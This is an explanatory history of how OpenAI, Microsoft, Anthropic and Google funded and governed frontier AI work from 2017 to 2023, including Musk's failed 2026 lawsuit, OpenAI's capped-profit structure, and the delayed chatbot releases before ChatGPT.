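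The case for Tesla came mainly from Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to work there. He argued in January 2018 that OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete with Google, and that publishing its research only helped Google copy it. He also thought that building a product from scratch would distract the researchers. Tesla already had factories and customers. He expected that, with OpenAI's help, it would have a working self-driving system in two or three years, and that this would sell enough cars to pay for AI research.

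Tesla did not have a fully self-driving car on sale by 2021, so a lab relying on that revenue would have been short of money. But Tesla's share price rose so much after 2019 that the company might have raised the money from investors instead. Control would have been a problem with either source of funding, because a merged OpenAI would have resembled DeepMind inside Google, with Musk in the position he had feared Page would occupy.

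Donations would have kept OpenAI independent, but nobody knows how much they could have paid for. Holden Karnofsky, an OpenAI director, ran the funder Open Philanthropy. Altman told Musk's aide Shivon Zilis that Karnofsky was "irked" by the for-profit plan and had suggested giving more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky had made no firm commitment. In December 2018 Altman wrote that OpenAI had enough money for about two years even if it grew aggressively, although some of that may already have come from investors. OpenAI was not close to bankruptcy when it stopped being a pure nonprofit. Without investors it could probably have continued as a research lab for several years, but with much smaller models than Google could afford.

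On 31 January 2018, Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and three weeks later he left the board. OpenAI (2018) said publicly that his departure would avoid a future conflict of interest with Tesla's work on AI, and that he would continue to donate and advise. It also named several new donors, including the programmer Jed McCaleb and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and said that Hoffman was giving significantly more. In December 2018, Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant without a dramatic change at 0% and wrote that it needed "billions per year immediately".

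As a nonprofit, OpenAI did much the same kind of research as DeepMind did under Google. Both labs trained programs to play games and worked for long periods without a product to sell. Ownership therefore made little visible difference to their early research agendas, but it made more difference to their scale. DeepMind's loss for 2017 alone was larger than the total OpenAI's nonprofit says it has raised.

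### Did Open Philanthropy's grant matter?

Open Philanthropy, a funder with a programme on catastrophic risks, joined OpenAI's donors in March 2017. Its *OpenAI General Support* (2017) describes a grant of $30 million over three years, which came with a board seat for Karnofsky. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance, and he planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this relationship with OpenAI, especially if advanced AI arrived within 20 years and OpenAI turned out to be one of the few labs that mattered.

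Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI as widely as possible, because it thought some discoveries might need to stay secret. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were advising it and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Critics objected to Open Philanthropy's grant almost at once. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), the blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman argued that if the grant was too small to matter to OpenAI, the lab must have been getting something else. He concluded that it was getting an endorsement as a venture that took safety seriously. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

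His premise looks weaker now that the donations are known. The grant was 3% of the $1 billion promised, but more than a fifth of what OpenAI says the nonprofit raised.

The later forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* considered whether OpenAI needed Open Philanthropy's grant. One participant, who had reread messages from 2016 and spoken to Karnofsky, put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". That claim is sound, because OpenAI had existed for over a year when Open Philanthropy announced the grant. The participant thought that without it, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit company earlier. The other donors might also have given more.

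Another participant asked whether, without the grant, OpenAI would have achieved enough to attract Microsoft's later investment. The participant compared research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million per draw, each with a 1% chance of being a breakthrough. A lab with $100 million would then have a 63% chance of at least one breakthrough, and another $30 million would raise it to 73%. If the lab could easily get far more money elsewhere, the grant would make much less difference.

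A critic of the analogy, who had sat on the board of the AI company Vicarious, replied that investors there had responded to a good story and smaller milestones, so OpenAI could have raised a smaller sum at a lower valuation without a breakthrough. That is plausible. The critic also suggested that OpenAI could have drawn on the original billion-dollar pledge, but this is doubtful because Musk refused in late 2017 to keep paying. The grant probably gave OpenAI more time as a nonprofit and somewhat better odds of impressing investors.

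The effect of the board seat is less clear. In the discussion, Karnofsky's defender said Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but admitted that the effect was hard to establish. OpenAI made the move to a for-profit company despite his reported annoyance, and he was still on the nonprofit's board when it announced the move in 2019.

### What the trial added

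Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity he had helped to fund. Before the trial, Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's journal. Musk's filing quoted the entry for 6 November 2017, in which Brockman and Sutskever concluded that they "truly want the b-corp". OpenAI published more of the entry to show that the two men were undecided. Sutskever had said he could be happy with the nonprofit, and Brockman wrote that it wasn't clear how they would get to a new company.

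The longer text of Brockman's journal did not always help OpenAI. Musk's lawyers had quoted Brockman's worry that Musk would correctly say they had not been honest about still wanting a for-profit company. In the full sentence, Brockman added "just without him". He also wrote that he and Sutskever wanted Musk out, and that converting the nonprofit without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI answered that they had kept trying to work with Musk and never told him they accepted his terms. The journal is good evidence of what Brockman wanted that autumn, but weaker evidence that anyone promised Musk OpenAI would stay a nonprofit.

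The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. OpenAI's lawyers argued that it had made no binding agreement to remain purely a nonprofit and could not have paid for its research as one, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026). PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reported that the other co-founders said Musk had known of the plans all along. Musk had at least seen the announcement of the capped-profit company before its release in March 2019, and he asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in it.

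On 18 May a nine-person advisory jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims. The cut-off dates for the three counts fell between August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The jury answered only the questions about timing, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reported, and neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise to Musk or misused a charity.

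The court also never had to decide how much Musk might be owed. The Decoder put his claim at $134 billion, while Capital Brief's *California jury sides with OpenAI, finds Musk claims filed too late* put it at more than $180 billion. Musk had also asked for Altman and Brockman to be removed and for OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company to be reversed.

Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He may struggle there, because appeals courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact. Gonzalez Rogers said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). In July, International Business Times Australia still described this appeal only as a promise. It reported that Musk's company xAI had a Ninth Circuit appeal under way in a separate trade secrets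 case, whose dismissal South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) had covered in June.

Musk's filings in his own case had also accused OpenAI and Microsoft of building a "for-profit monopoly". Coverage of the verdict leaves the status of that allegation unclear. A separate antitrust suit in Texas concerned Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into the iPhone. By September 2026, the plaintiff, then called SpaceXAI, had settled with Apple but was still suing OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*.

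## OpenAI's capped-profit company and Microsoft's money, 2019–early 2023

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company whose investors could profit only up to a fixed limit. Anything above the limit would go to OpenAI's nonprofit, which would also control the company. Microsoft invested $1 billion four months later, and by early 2023 its commitments totaled $13 billion. Over the same period OpenAI trained far larger language models and began to charge for access to them instead of publishing them. OpenAI's leaders had planned part of this before Microsoft agreed to fund any of it.

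### Who controlled the company

The new company, OpenAI LP, was a limited partnership. The nonprofit ran the business as general partner. Investors and employees were limited partners, which gave them a share of the profits but no right to manage the business. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the 2026 trial of Musk's suit against OpenAI centred on his complaint that the nonprofit had handed its staff and intellectual property to the for-profit business in return for a stake in it.

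When OpenAI announced the company, the nonprofit's board had eight members (OpenAI, 2019). Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were employees. The others were Karnofsky, Hoffman, Zilis, the Quora co-founder Adam D'Angelo and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts. Investors and employees signed an agreement that OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, came first "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

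The published rules covered stakes in OpenAI but not directors' other ties. Hoffman's charitable foundation was among the first investors, and he sat on Microsoft's board, as GeekWire noted in its trial coverage.

OpenAI later put more companies between the nonprofit and the business. By 2025, Crouse reported, the nonprofit owned a management company that controlled the for-profit, and a holding company pooled the interests of the nonprofit, the employees and most investors. Microsoft held a minority economic interest. Control still rested with the nonprofit's board, which chose its own new members.

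### How the cap worked

Suppose an investor puts in an amount I for a share s of the company, with a cap of m times the investment. If the company eventually pays out a total value V, the rule is:

Investor receives: the smaller of s × V and m × I

Nonprofit receives from that stake: s × V − m × I, or nothing if this is negative

OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment (m = 100). TechCrunch pointed out that somebody who invested $10 million would reach the cap only after making $1 billion. The table is based on the assumption that the $10 million bought 1% of a company then worth $1 billion.

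| Value of the company | 1% share without a cap | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives from this stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million | $0 |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $0 |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |

The example leaves out later share sales, which would dilute the 1%, and any stake the nonprofit itself held. The cap limits the investor's return only once V passes m × I / s. Since I / s is what the company was worth when the investor bought in, a 100-times cap has no effect until the company is worth 100 times as much.

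OpenAI's leaders capped investors' returns so that investors would not own most of the value of AGI if the company built it. They expected that value to exceed what the company owed investors by orders of magnitude. An investor who had reached the cap would also gain nothing by pressing for more profit. Below the cap, however, investors had the same incentives as those in any other start-up, so the cap could redistribute a windfall but did little to slow the company before then.

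Critics thought the cap of 100 times the money invested was too high to constrain investors. Very few start-up investments return that much, and TechCrunch reported worries that OpenAI would end up no different from other AI start-ups. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, had similar doubts in private. In an email of July 2019, she wrote that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". If OpenAI succeeded, she expected Microsoft to make most of its money from the deal by selling cloud computing.

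OpenAI had promised lower multiples for later investors, and Microsoft got one. Its return was capped at $92 billion on a $13 billion investment, or about seven times its money, according to deal documents that Fortune (2023) obtained. That was still a very large sum for OpenAI, which expected to lose more than $508 million in 2022.

*The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reported that OpenAI's first investors would be the first to get their money back. Microsoft would then take 75% of profits until it had recovered its $13 billion, which would take about $17 billion of profit. After that it would take 49% until it reached its $92 billion cap, while other investors and employees shared another 49% up to some $150 billion. That would leave about 2% for the nonprofit during this stage. OpenAI would have had to make roughly $180 billion to $205 billion in total profit before Microsoft reached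 its cap, depending on whether the cap included the original $13 billion.

The cap was also due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, according to a footnote in a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that GeekWire described in its trial coverage. At that rate the cap would double in about four years, so the longer OpenAI took to become profitable, the more it would owe.

Even a high cap can leave the nonprofit a lot of money if the company grows enough. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argued that the nonprofit still held most of OpenAI's future profits just before the company gave up the cap. OpenAI (2025) announced in May that a public benefit corporation would replace the capped-profit company. Hood's judgement was reasonable in 2019, when few people expected OpenAI to be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but it was less true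 by 2025.

### Why Microsoft invested

Musk's lawsuit, which accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI's leaders betray the charity, made much of Microsoft's internal correspondence public. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents. The record is partial, because Musk's lawyers chose the latest batch to support his case, but it is unusually detailed about why Microsoft first refused OpenAI and then changed its mind.

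In August 2017 Altman asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for a large amount of computing power to train a team of programs to play *Dota 2*. Jason Zander, a cloud executive, thought the publicity would help but said he would not "take a complete bath" on the deal. OpenAI took the project to Google. In early 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as only a source of chips, "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough. In an email quoted by TechCentral.ie, Nadella wrote that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it might help Microsoft get ahead.

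Scott also wondered in March 2018 whether OpenAI's big donors knew it was planning a commercial arm. He testified in 2026 that he had been thinking of Hoffman, not Musk. Later in 2018, over dinner with Altman, Scott learned that Hoffman was investing in the new company.

By June 2019 Scott was more afraid of Google. He emailed Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" when he looked at how far Microsoft had fallen behind in training models. Nadella forwarded the email to Hood to explain why he wanted the deal. Scott and Hood then asked Microsoft's board for $1 billion. Their memo argued that Microsoft lacked experience and talent, and needed a customer whose demands would show its engineers what infrastructure to build. Gates wanted Microsoft to do the work itself. Nadella said in his deposition that he and Scott had settled on OpenAI because its work on large language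 models looked more promising than other approaches.

### What Microsoft received

| Date | Money | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion, with an option for a second | Exclusive supply of OpenAI's cloud computing; a commercial licence; approval rights over major decisions |
| September 2020 | No new investment announced | An exclusive licence to GPT-3 |
| March 2021 | Up to $2 billion | Microsoft did not disclose the deal until January 2023 |
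| January 2023 | Up to $10 billion | The profit split described above |

Microsoft (2019) announced the first deal as an exclusive computing partnership. Some observers guessed that most of the $1 billion would come as credit for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, but Brockman replied that it was cash, as SiliconANGLE (2019) reported. OpenAI could spend cash on salaries, but not credits. Much of the money was still likely to return to Microsoft, since OpenAI had agreed to buy its computing there. But in November 2023, Semafor reported that Microsoft was paying that year's investment in instalments and that a significant part of it consisted of cloud computing.

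Microsoft stood to gain from OpenAI's revenue as well as its profit. Press reports later put Microsoft's share of the revenue at 20%, which OpenAI owed even while it was losing money.

Microsoft did not get a vote on how OpenAI's managers ran the company (Fortune, 2025). Kahn (2019) reported that Microsoft had a right to a seat on the nonprofit's board and had not used it. Its approval rights were more useful. Changes to OpenAI's structure, payouts to partners, and any merger or dissolution needed the consent of limited partners who had contributed most of the capital. Microsoft had contributed 85% in 2019 and 98% later, so all of these decisions needed its consent. Michael Wetter, who worked on the deals at Microsoft, testified that Microsoft had never rejected a request. The veto could still have mattered if OpenAI's leaders avoided proposals they expected Microsoft to refuse.

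The nonprofit kept one strong right, its board's power to end Microsoft's licences by declaring that OpenAI had reached AGI. This gave the nonprofit and Microsoft opposite interests in how AGI was defined. Brockman claimed only that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology short of AGI.

### The decision to scale language models

Before Microsoft invested, OpenAI's leaders had already decided to spend far more on compute. They wrote in March 2019 that they had "decided to scale much faster than we'd planned" and would need billions of dollars. A year earlier, OpenAI researchers had published data showing that the compute used in the largest AI training runs was doubling every three to four months.

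OpenAI's results with language gave it a use for the money. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that learned to write by predicting the next word in a large collection of web pages. OpenAI trained the model in four sizes, and the larger versions did better on most tests.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They tracked a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, and found that it fell as a power of the compute C used in training:

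loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute therefore reduces the loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. A thousand times the compute reduces it by about 29%. These gains are small for the money, but the trend held over more than seven orders of magnitude, so a lab could estimate the reduction before paying for the compute. The formula doesn't predict which abilities come with a lower loss, and OpenAI still had to bet that they would be worth the cost.

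GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations to train, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, or about 65 times as many as GPT-3.

The dates of Microsoft's investments show which models they could have helped fund. OpenAI built GPT-2 without them. It trained GPT-3 on a supercomputer the two companies had put together within six months of the 2019 deal, according to GeekWire. GPT-4, the model people most often connect with Microsoft's $10 billion deal, finished training in August 2022, five months before that deal, so OpenAI must have relied on Microsoft's earlier money and machines to train it.

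Donors might have been able to pay for GPT-3. The cloud company Lambda estimated in 2020 that the final training run would cost about $4.6 million at market prices, and the nonprofit had raised roughly $135 million, though the estimate excludes failed runs, smaller experiments and salaries. Donors could not have paid for GPT-4. Altman said it had cost more than $100 million, and Kahn reported that OpenAI expected to spend $416 million on computing and data in 2022 alone, about three times what donors had given the nonprofit in total.

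Some former employees thought Microsoft had also influenced what OpenAI worked on. They told Kahn that a broad research agenda shrank to mostly language, and that pressure to concentrate on large language models grew after the 2019 investment because those models could be sold soonest. But Nadella's testimony suggests that OpenAI had already chosen this direction, and that Microsoft invested because of it. Both accounts may be right, in that OpenAI's researchers had found a promising approach and an investor who wanted products made it harder to work on anything else.

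### From staged release to paid access

OpenAI began to hold models back while it was still a pure nonprofit. When it announced GPT-2, it published only the smallest version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November 2019, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduate students at Brown University had already published their own replica in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing, so OpenAI's caution kept a model of that kind from the public for about six months.

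OpenAI did not sell GPT-2, and in July 2019 it planned to license some of its technologies through Microsoft rather than sell products itself. It wrote that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs, "but that would mean changing our focus" (OpenAI, 2019).

Eleven months later it launched a paid API, a service that let other companies' software send text to OpenAI's models and receive a reply. Customers never got a copy of the model. OpenAI argued that the API would pay for research and let it cut off anyone who misused the system. Mira Murati, a senior executive, later told Kahn that the company had expected people to use GPT-3 for political disinformation but found that the most common abuse was advertising spam.

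Former employees told Kahn that the API also protected OpenAI's intellectual property and revenue, and one called the talk of safety "just a fig leaf for business concerns". This person cited DALL-E 2, a program that turns descriptions into pictures. OpenAI had limited access to it because of possible misuse, then quickly changed course once Midjourney and Stability AI released competing products. OpenAI said careful testing had given it confidence in its safeguards.

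In September 2020, Microsoft received an exclusive licence that let it build GPT-3 into its own products, while everyone else had to rent access through the API. Musk tweeted that this was "the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. That October, according to meeting notes, Microsoft executives discussed the perception that they were "effectively owning" the lab.

Sutskever had expected since 2016 that OpenAI would share less as AGI approached, so it would probably have become somewhat less open whoever funded it. Microsoft's influence is easier to see in the pressure to earn money. In February 2021, while negotiating the second investment, Altman told Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". In 2022, people inside OpenAI cited $100 million in revenue more often than any other goal, according to notes Murati made at the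 time. She testified that Altman had described the target as important for securing further investment from Microsoft. OpenAI expanded its sales effort and its business with large companies.

OpenAI seems to have missed the target by a wide margin, since the deal documents projected just under $30 million of revenue for 2022. Microsoft invested anyway, after the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November. The target was not a strict condition, but it still affected how OpenAI's staff spent the year. Sutskever accepted that the partnership had created an "expectation" of useful products. Brockman thought the alternative would have been worse, because OpenAI would have had to hire the thousands of salespeople that Microsoft already had.

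### Whether anyone else would have paid

OpenAI could have bought its computing from another company. Before Microsoft became its supplier, Amazon had provided $50 million worth of computing for $10 million, and Google had taken on the *Dota 2* work. In 2018, Scott worried that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff".

Finding another investor of Microsoft's size would have been harder. Altman told Scott in 2018 that he was raising $500 million, but if Microsoft's $1 billion was 85% of the limited partners' capital in 2019, the other limited partners had contributed only about $180 million. Nadella testified that Microsoft had backed a lab that no one else was willing to fund. The figures are consistent with his testimony, though he was defending his company in court and OpenAI may have stopped looking once Microsoft was interested. With $180 million and a cheap cloud contract, OpenAI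 could probably have trained something like GPT-3, perhaps a year or two later, but it would have needed another giant company's backing to train GPT-4 by 2022.

Microsoft's money added more to OpenAI's computing than to the industry's total, because some of the chips would otherwise have trained Microsoft's own models. This comparison leaves out any effect OpenAI's example had on how quickly Google and other rivals scaled up language models. Nadella called the investment a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, and its own AI teams had to go without. By April 2022 he was worried about how dependent Microsoft had become on OpenAI. He wrote to colleagues that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM and OpenAI to become the next Microsoft, referring to IBM's decision to let Microsoft, then a small supplier, provide the software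 for its personal computers.

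## Anthropic's founding, ChatGPT and Google's response, 2020–2023

In December 2020, seven months after OpenAI described GPT-3, several of the people who had built it resigned to start a competitor. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, who ran safety and policy, led the group and founded Anthropic in early 2021. By the summer of 2022, Anthropic and Google both had working chatbots, and Google had built its first more than two years earlier. OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, to the public before either of them, on 30 November 2022. The three companies had similar technology, so their different choices about releasing it help show how much governance affects deployment.

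### Why the Amodeis left OpenAI

OpenAI described the departure as friendly and as a difference in emphasis. In a post of 29 December, OpenAI (2020) wrote that Amodei and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Altman said he looked forward to working with them. In the same post, OpenAI put Mira Murati in charge of research, product and partnerships together, six months after it began selling access to GPT-3.

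Amodei has described a more serious disagreement over safety. At a 2025 Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that he and his future co-founders were among the first to see that more compute and data would keep improving models. He thought OpenAI's leaders broadly agreed but did not take the safety implications seriously, though he declined to go into detail. By his account, the two sides agreed on whether to scale, and both companies continued to do so.

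Some accounts link the split to Microsoft's money. Perrigo, in *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy* (2024), wrote that the group discussed leaving when OpenAI had "just signed" its $1 billion deal, but Microsoft had announced it in July 2019, well over a year before the resignations. According to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga*, Amodei has also said that he was not against selling AI and had helped to commercialise GPT-3. He wanted safety designed in from the start, and thought it unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision.

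A 2026 Wall Street Journal report, reprinted by To Vima, gives a more personal account based on interviews with current and former employees of both companies. It traces the tension to an argument in early 2016 at the house the Amodeis shared. Brockman wanted AI developers to tell the whole country what was coming, while Dario Amodei thought the government should be told about sensitive matters first. In 2017 Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever to list what each employee had contributed, and OpenAI then dismissed between 10% and 20% of its 60 staff, which Amodei thought was needlessly cruel. After Musk left, Amodei agreed to stay if Altman kept Brockman and Sutskever from being in charge. He later learned that Altman had told the two men they could fire Altman if he did a bad job.

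These quarrels soon affected the research. Brockman wanted to join the language-model project, but Daniela Amodei, who led it with the researcher Alec Radford, offered to step down rather than let him join. In early 2020, Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send negative feedback about him to the board, which included Karnofsky, by then Daniela's husband. The Amodeis denied the accusation.

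Late that year Altman went to Dario Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. To keep him, Altman would have had to give up much of his authority over research. In his last weeks Amodei wrote a memo contrasting "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which study the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

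The Journal's sources were recalling events from years before. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave each side a reason to shape the story. The personal and safety explanations can both be true, because OpenAI's safety depended heavily on its leaders' judgement, and a person who spoke to Amodei in 2020 told Perrigo that Amodei distrusted Altman and Brockman.

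Perrigo counted seven people who resigned to found Anthropic and seven more who followed soon after. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (June 2021) reported at least eleven. The group included Jared Kaplan, who had worked on the scaling laws, and Tom Brown, one of the main engineers of GPT-3. OpenAI kept its models and its contract with Microsoft, but it could not stop these people from using what they knew.

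### Money from people who shared the founders' worries

Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, who had invested in DeepMind and donated to OpenAI, led the round. Dustin Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also invested. In Anthropic's announcement, Amodei said the company expected to "concentrate on research in the immediate term".

Reports differ on the company's valuation in this round. Singh's *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains* (2026) gives it as $461 million, while Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) gives it as $623 million. If both figures include the new money, investors bought between a fifth and just over a quarter of the company. Tallinn's own share is not public.

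According to Singh, individuals dominated Anthropic's early funding rounds, and many had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited money or effort. Many effective altruists already thought advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Neither of the first two rounds is known to have included a product deadline or an exclusive licence like Microsoft's, and no venture capital firm led a round until 2023. The founders could therefore spend their first two years on research without having to show revenue.

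In April 2022 Anthropic announced a second, much larger round of $580 million, at a valuation that Singh gives as $3 billion. Anthropic reported that Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round and that two of his senior colleagues also took part. According to The New Indian Express' *Five things to know about Anthropic* (2026), FTX put in $500 million, about 86% of the total, but received only non-voting shares. The investment therefore gave Bankman-Fried no control over Anthropic.

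FTX filed for bankruptcy that November, nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud for taking customers' deposits, and FTX's bankruptcy managers had to sell its assets to repay those customers. By early 2024, FTX's stake in Anthropic was about 7.8%, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* (2024) reported that the managers planned to sell most of the stake for $884 million. A fund linked to the Abu Dhabi government was buying nearly $500 million of it, and the other buyers included the trading firm Jane Street.

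The managers of FTX's bankruptcy had to recover money for its creditors, whatever the sale meant for Anthropic. The largest block of shares went to a foreign government's fund, but Bankman-Fried had invested on terms that gave the shares no votes. Those terms protected the founders' control from a bankruptcy that nobody involved seems to have foreseen.

In its first sixteen months, Anthropic announced $704 million of funding, more than five times what OpenAI says its nonprofit had ever raised. This weakens the argument that only a giant company could have paid for a new frontier lab. But Anthropic's investors received shares that could make them rich, and they invested after GPT-3 had shown what larger models could do. Without FTX, Anthropic would have had only $204 million, which might have paid for the first Claude but would not have lasted long afterwards. Amodei told Perrigo that Claude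 3, released in 2024, cost between $30 million and $300 million to train.

Google was the first giant company to invest in Anthropic. The Financial Times reported in February 2023 that Google had put in about $300 million in late 2022 for roughly 10% of Anthropic, and that the deal required Anthropic to spend the money on Google's cloud computing. Documents from a later court case showed that Google's stake carried no votes and no board seat. Google also joined a $450 million round in May 2023, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). Google was now Anthropic's investor, supplier and competitor, but it still had no formal say over Anthropic's releases.

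### The chatbots that Anthropic and Google held back

Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 employees. According to Perrigo, Amodei himself decided not to release it. Amodei wanted more time for safety tests and feared that a release would start a race between companies. He later told Perrigo, "I suspect it was the right thing to do", but added that it was "not totally clear-cut".

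Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed Claude's release by roughly six months. When Claude came out in March 2023, ChatGPT had already been available for more than three months, so fear of starting a race can explain only the first part of the delay. Safety testing and turning a research model into a product presumably account for much of the rest. In a 2026 podcast reported by NDTV, Amodei estimated that the world had "probably" gained a few months. He also thought that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI.

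Most of the evidence for Amodei's motives comes from his own later statements, and the story has helped Anthropic's reputation. Perrigo found that many people in AI safety took the decision as proof that the company put safety ahead of money. Still, Anthropic had a capable model and did not sell it. Holding back was easier than it looks in hindsight. Anthropic had no customers to disappoint and had raised $580 million a few months earlier, and FTX, which supplied most of that money, could not vote. Nobody knew yet that a chatbot would become one of the fastest-growing products in history.

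Google's managers had much more to lose. In January 2020 Google's researchers described Meena, a chatbot trained on public social media conversations. Raters scored its replies 79% for sense and specificity, against 86% for humans. Two of its creators, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted the public to try it. According to a Wall Street Journal report of March 2023, Google executives refused because the program did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Google announced a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021 and kept that inside the company too. De Freitas and Shazeer left that year to found Character.AI, a chatbot company.

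Google's executives had good reasons to be cautious about releasing a chatbot. Such chatbots confidently state falsehoods and can repeat abuse from their training data, and people would have blamed Google for both. In December 2022, after ChatGPT's release, Google's AI chief Jeff Dean told staff that the company faced more "reputational risk" than a start-up. Google also had search advertising to protect, which earned it about $162 billion in 2022, more than half of Alphabet's revenue. A chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for adverts and costs more to run than an ordinary search. It is hard to tell how much each reason mattered, because they all favoured waiting.

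Larry Page and Sergey Brin had enough votes to overrule the managers, but there is no public sign that they tried to do so over LaMDA. Google started to loosen its position before ChatGPT appeared. In August 2022 it began letting small groups of the public try LaMDA in a few restricted settings, such as imagining a place or breaking a goal into steps.

### OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT

OpenAI had less to build for ChatGPT than its rivals might have supposed, because it started with a model from its GPT-3.5 series, and paying customers had been using versions of GPT-3.5 for months. Its researchers had people rank the model's replies, then trained it further to produce the kind people preferred. They also gave it a simple chat page that anyone could use for free.

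The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI's executives had told staff in mid-November 2022 to prepare a chatbot for release, and that ChatGPT appeared thirteen days later. The executives had planned to release GPT-4 first, but worried that a competitor would get ahead. The Atlantic later reported that OpenAI's leaders had heard Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Claude's existence seems to have encouraged a race, even though Amodei had delayed its release partly to avoid one.

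OpenAI called ChatGPT a "research preview", and its staff did not expect much. Brockman told Fortune that he had doubted it would work. A million people signed up within five days, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. OpenAI had no search business to protect and was far behind its revenue target for the year. Running a free chatbot would take a lot of computing power, but an embarrassing answer would harm OpenAI less than it would harm Google.

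Helen Toner, then a member of the nonprofit's board, said in a 2024 podcast that the company had not told the board about ChatGPT in advance and that the directors learned of it from Twitter. She must have meant the outside directors, since Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also on the board. Altman said he disagreed with her recollection, and that OpenAI had talked a lot with the board about its release plans and had thought of ChatGPT as a low-key preview. Both accounts could be true if the board had discussed releases in general but had not been given a date for ChatGPT's.

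Altman's 2015 plan required staff to get the board's consent before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity. ChatGPT was a new way to use an existing kind of model, and OpenAI's managers could reasonably have thought that it fell well short of that threshold. As a result, the board had no part in the company's most consequential release up to then. A right to approve dangerous releases gives directors little control if managers decide which releases are dangerous.

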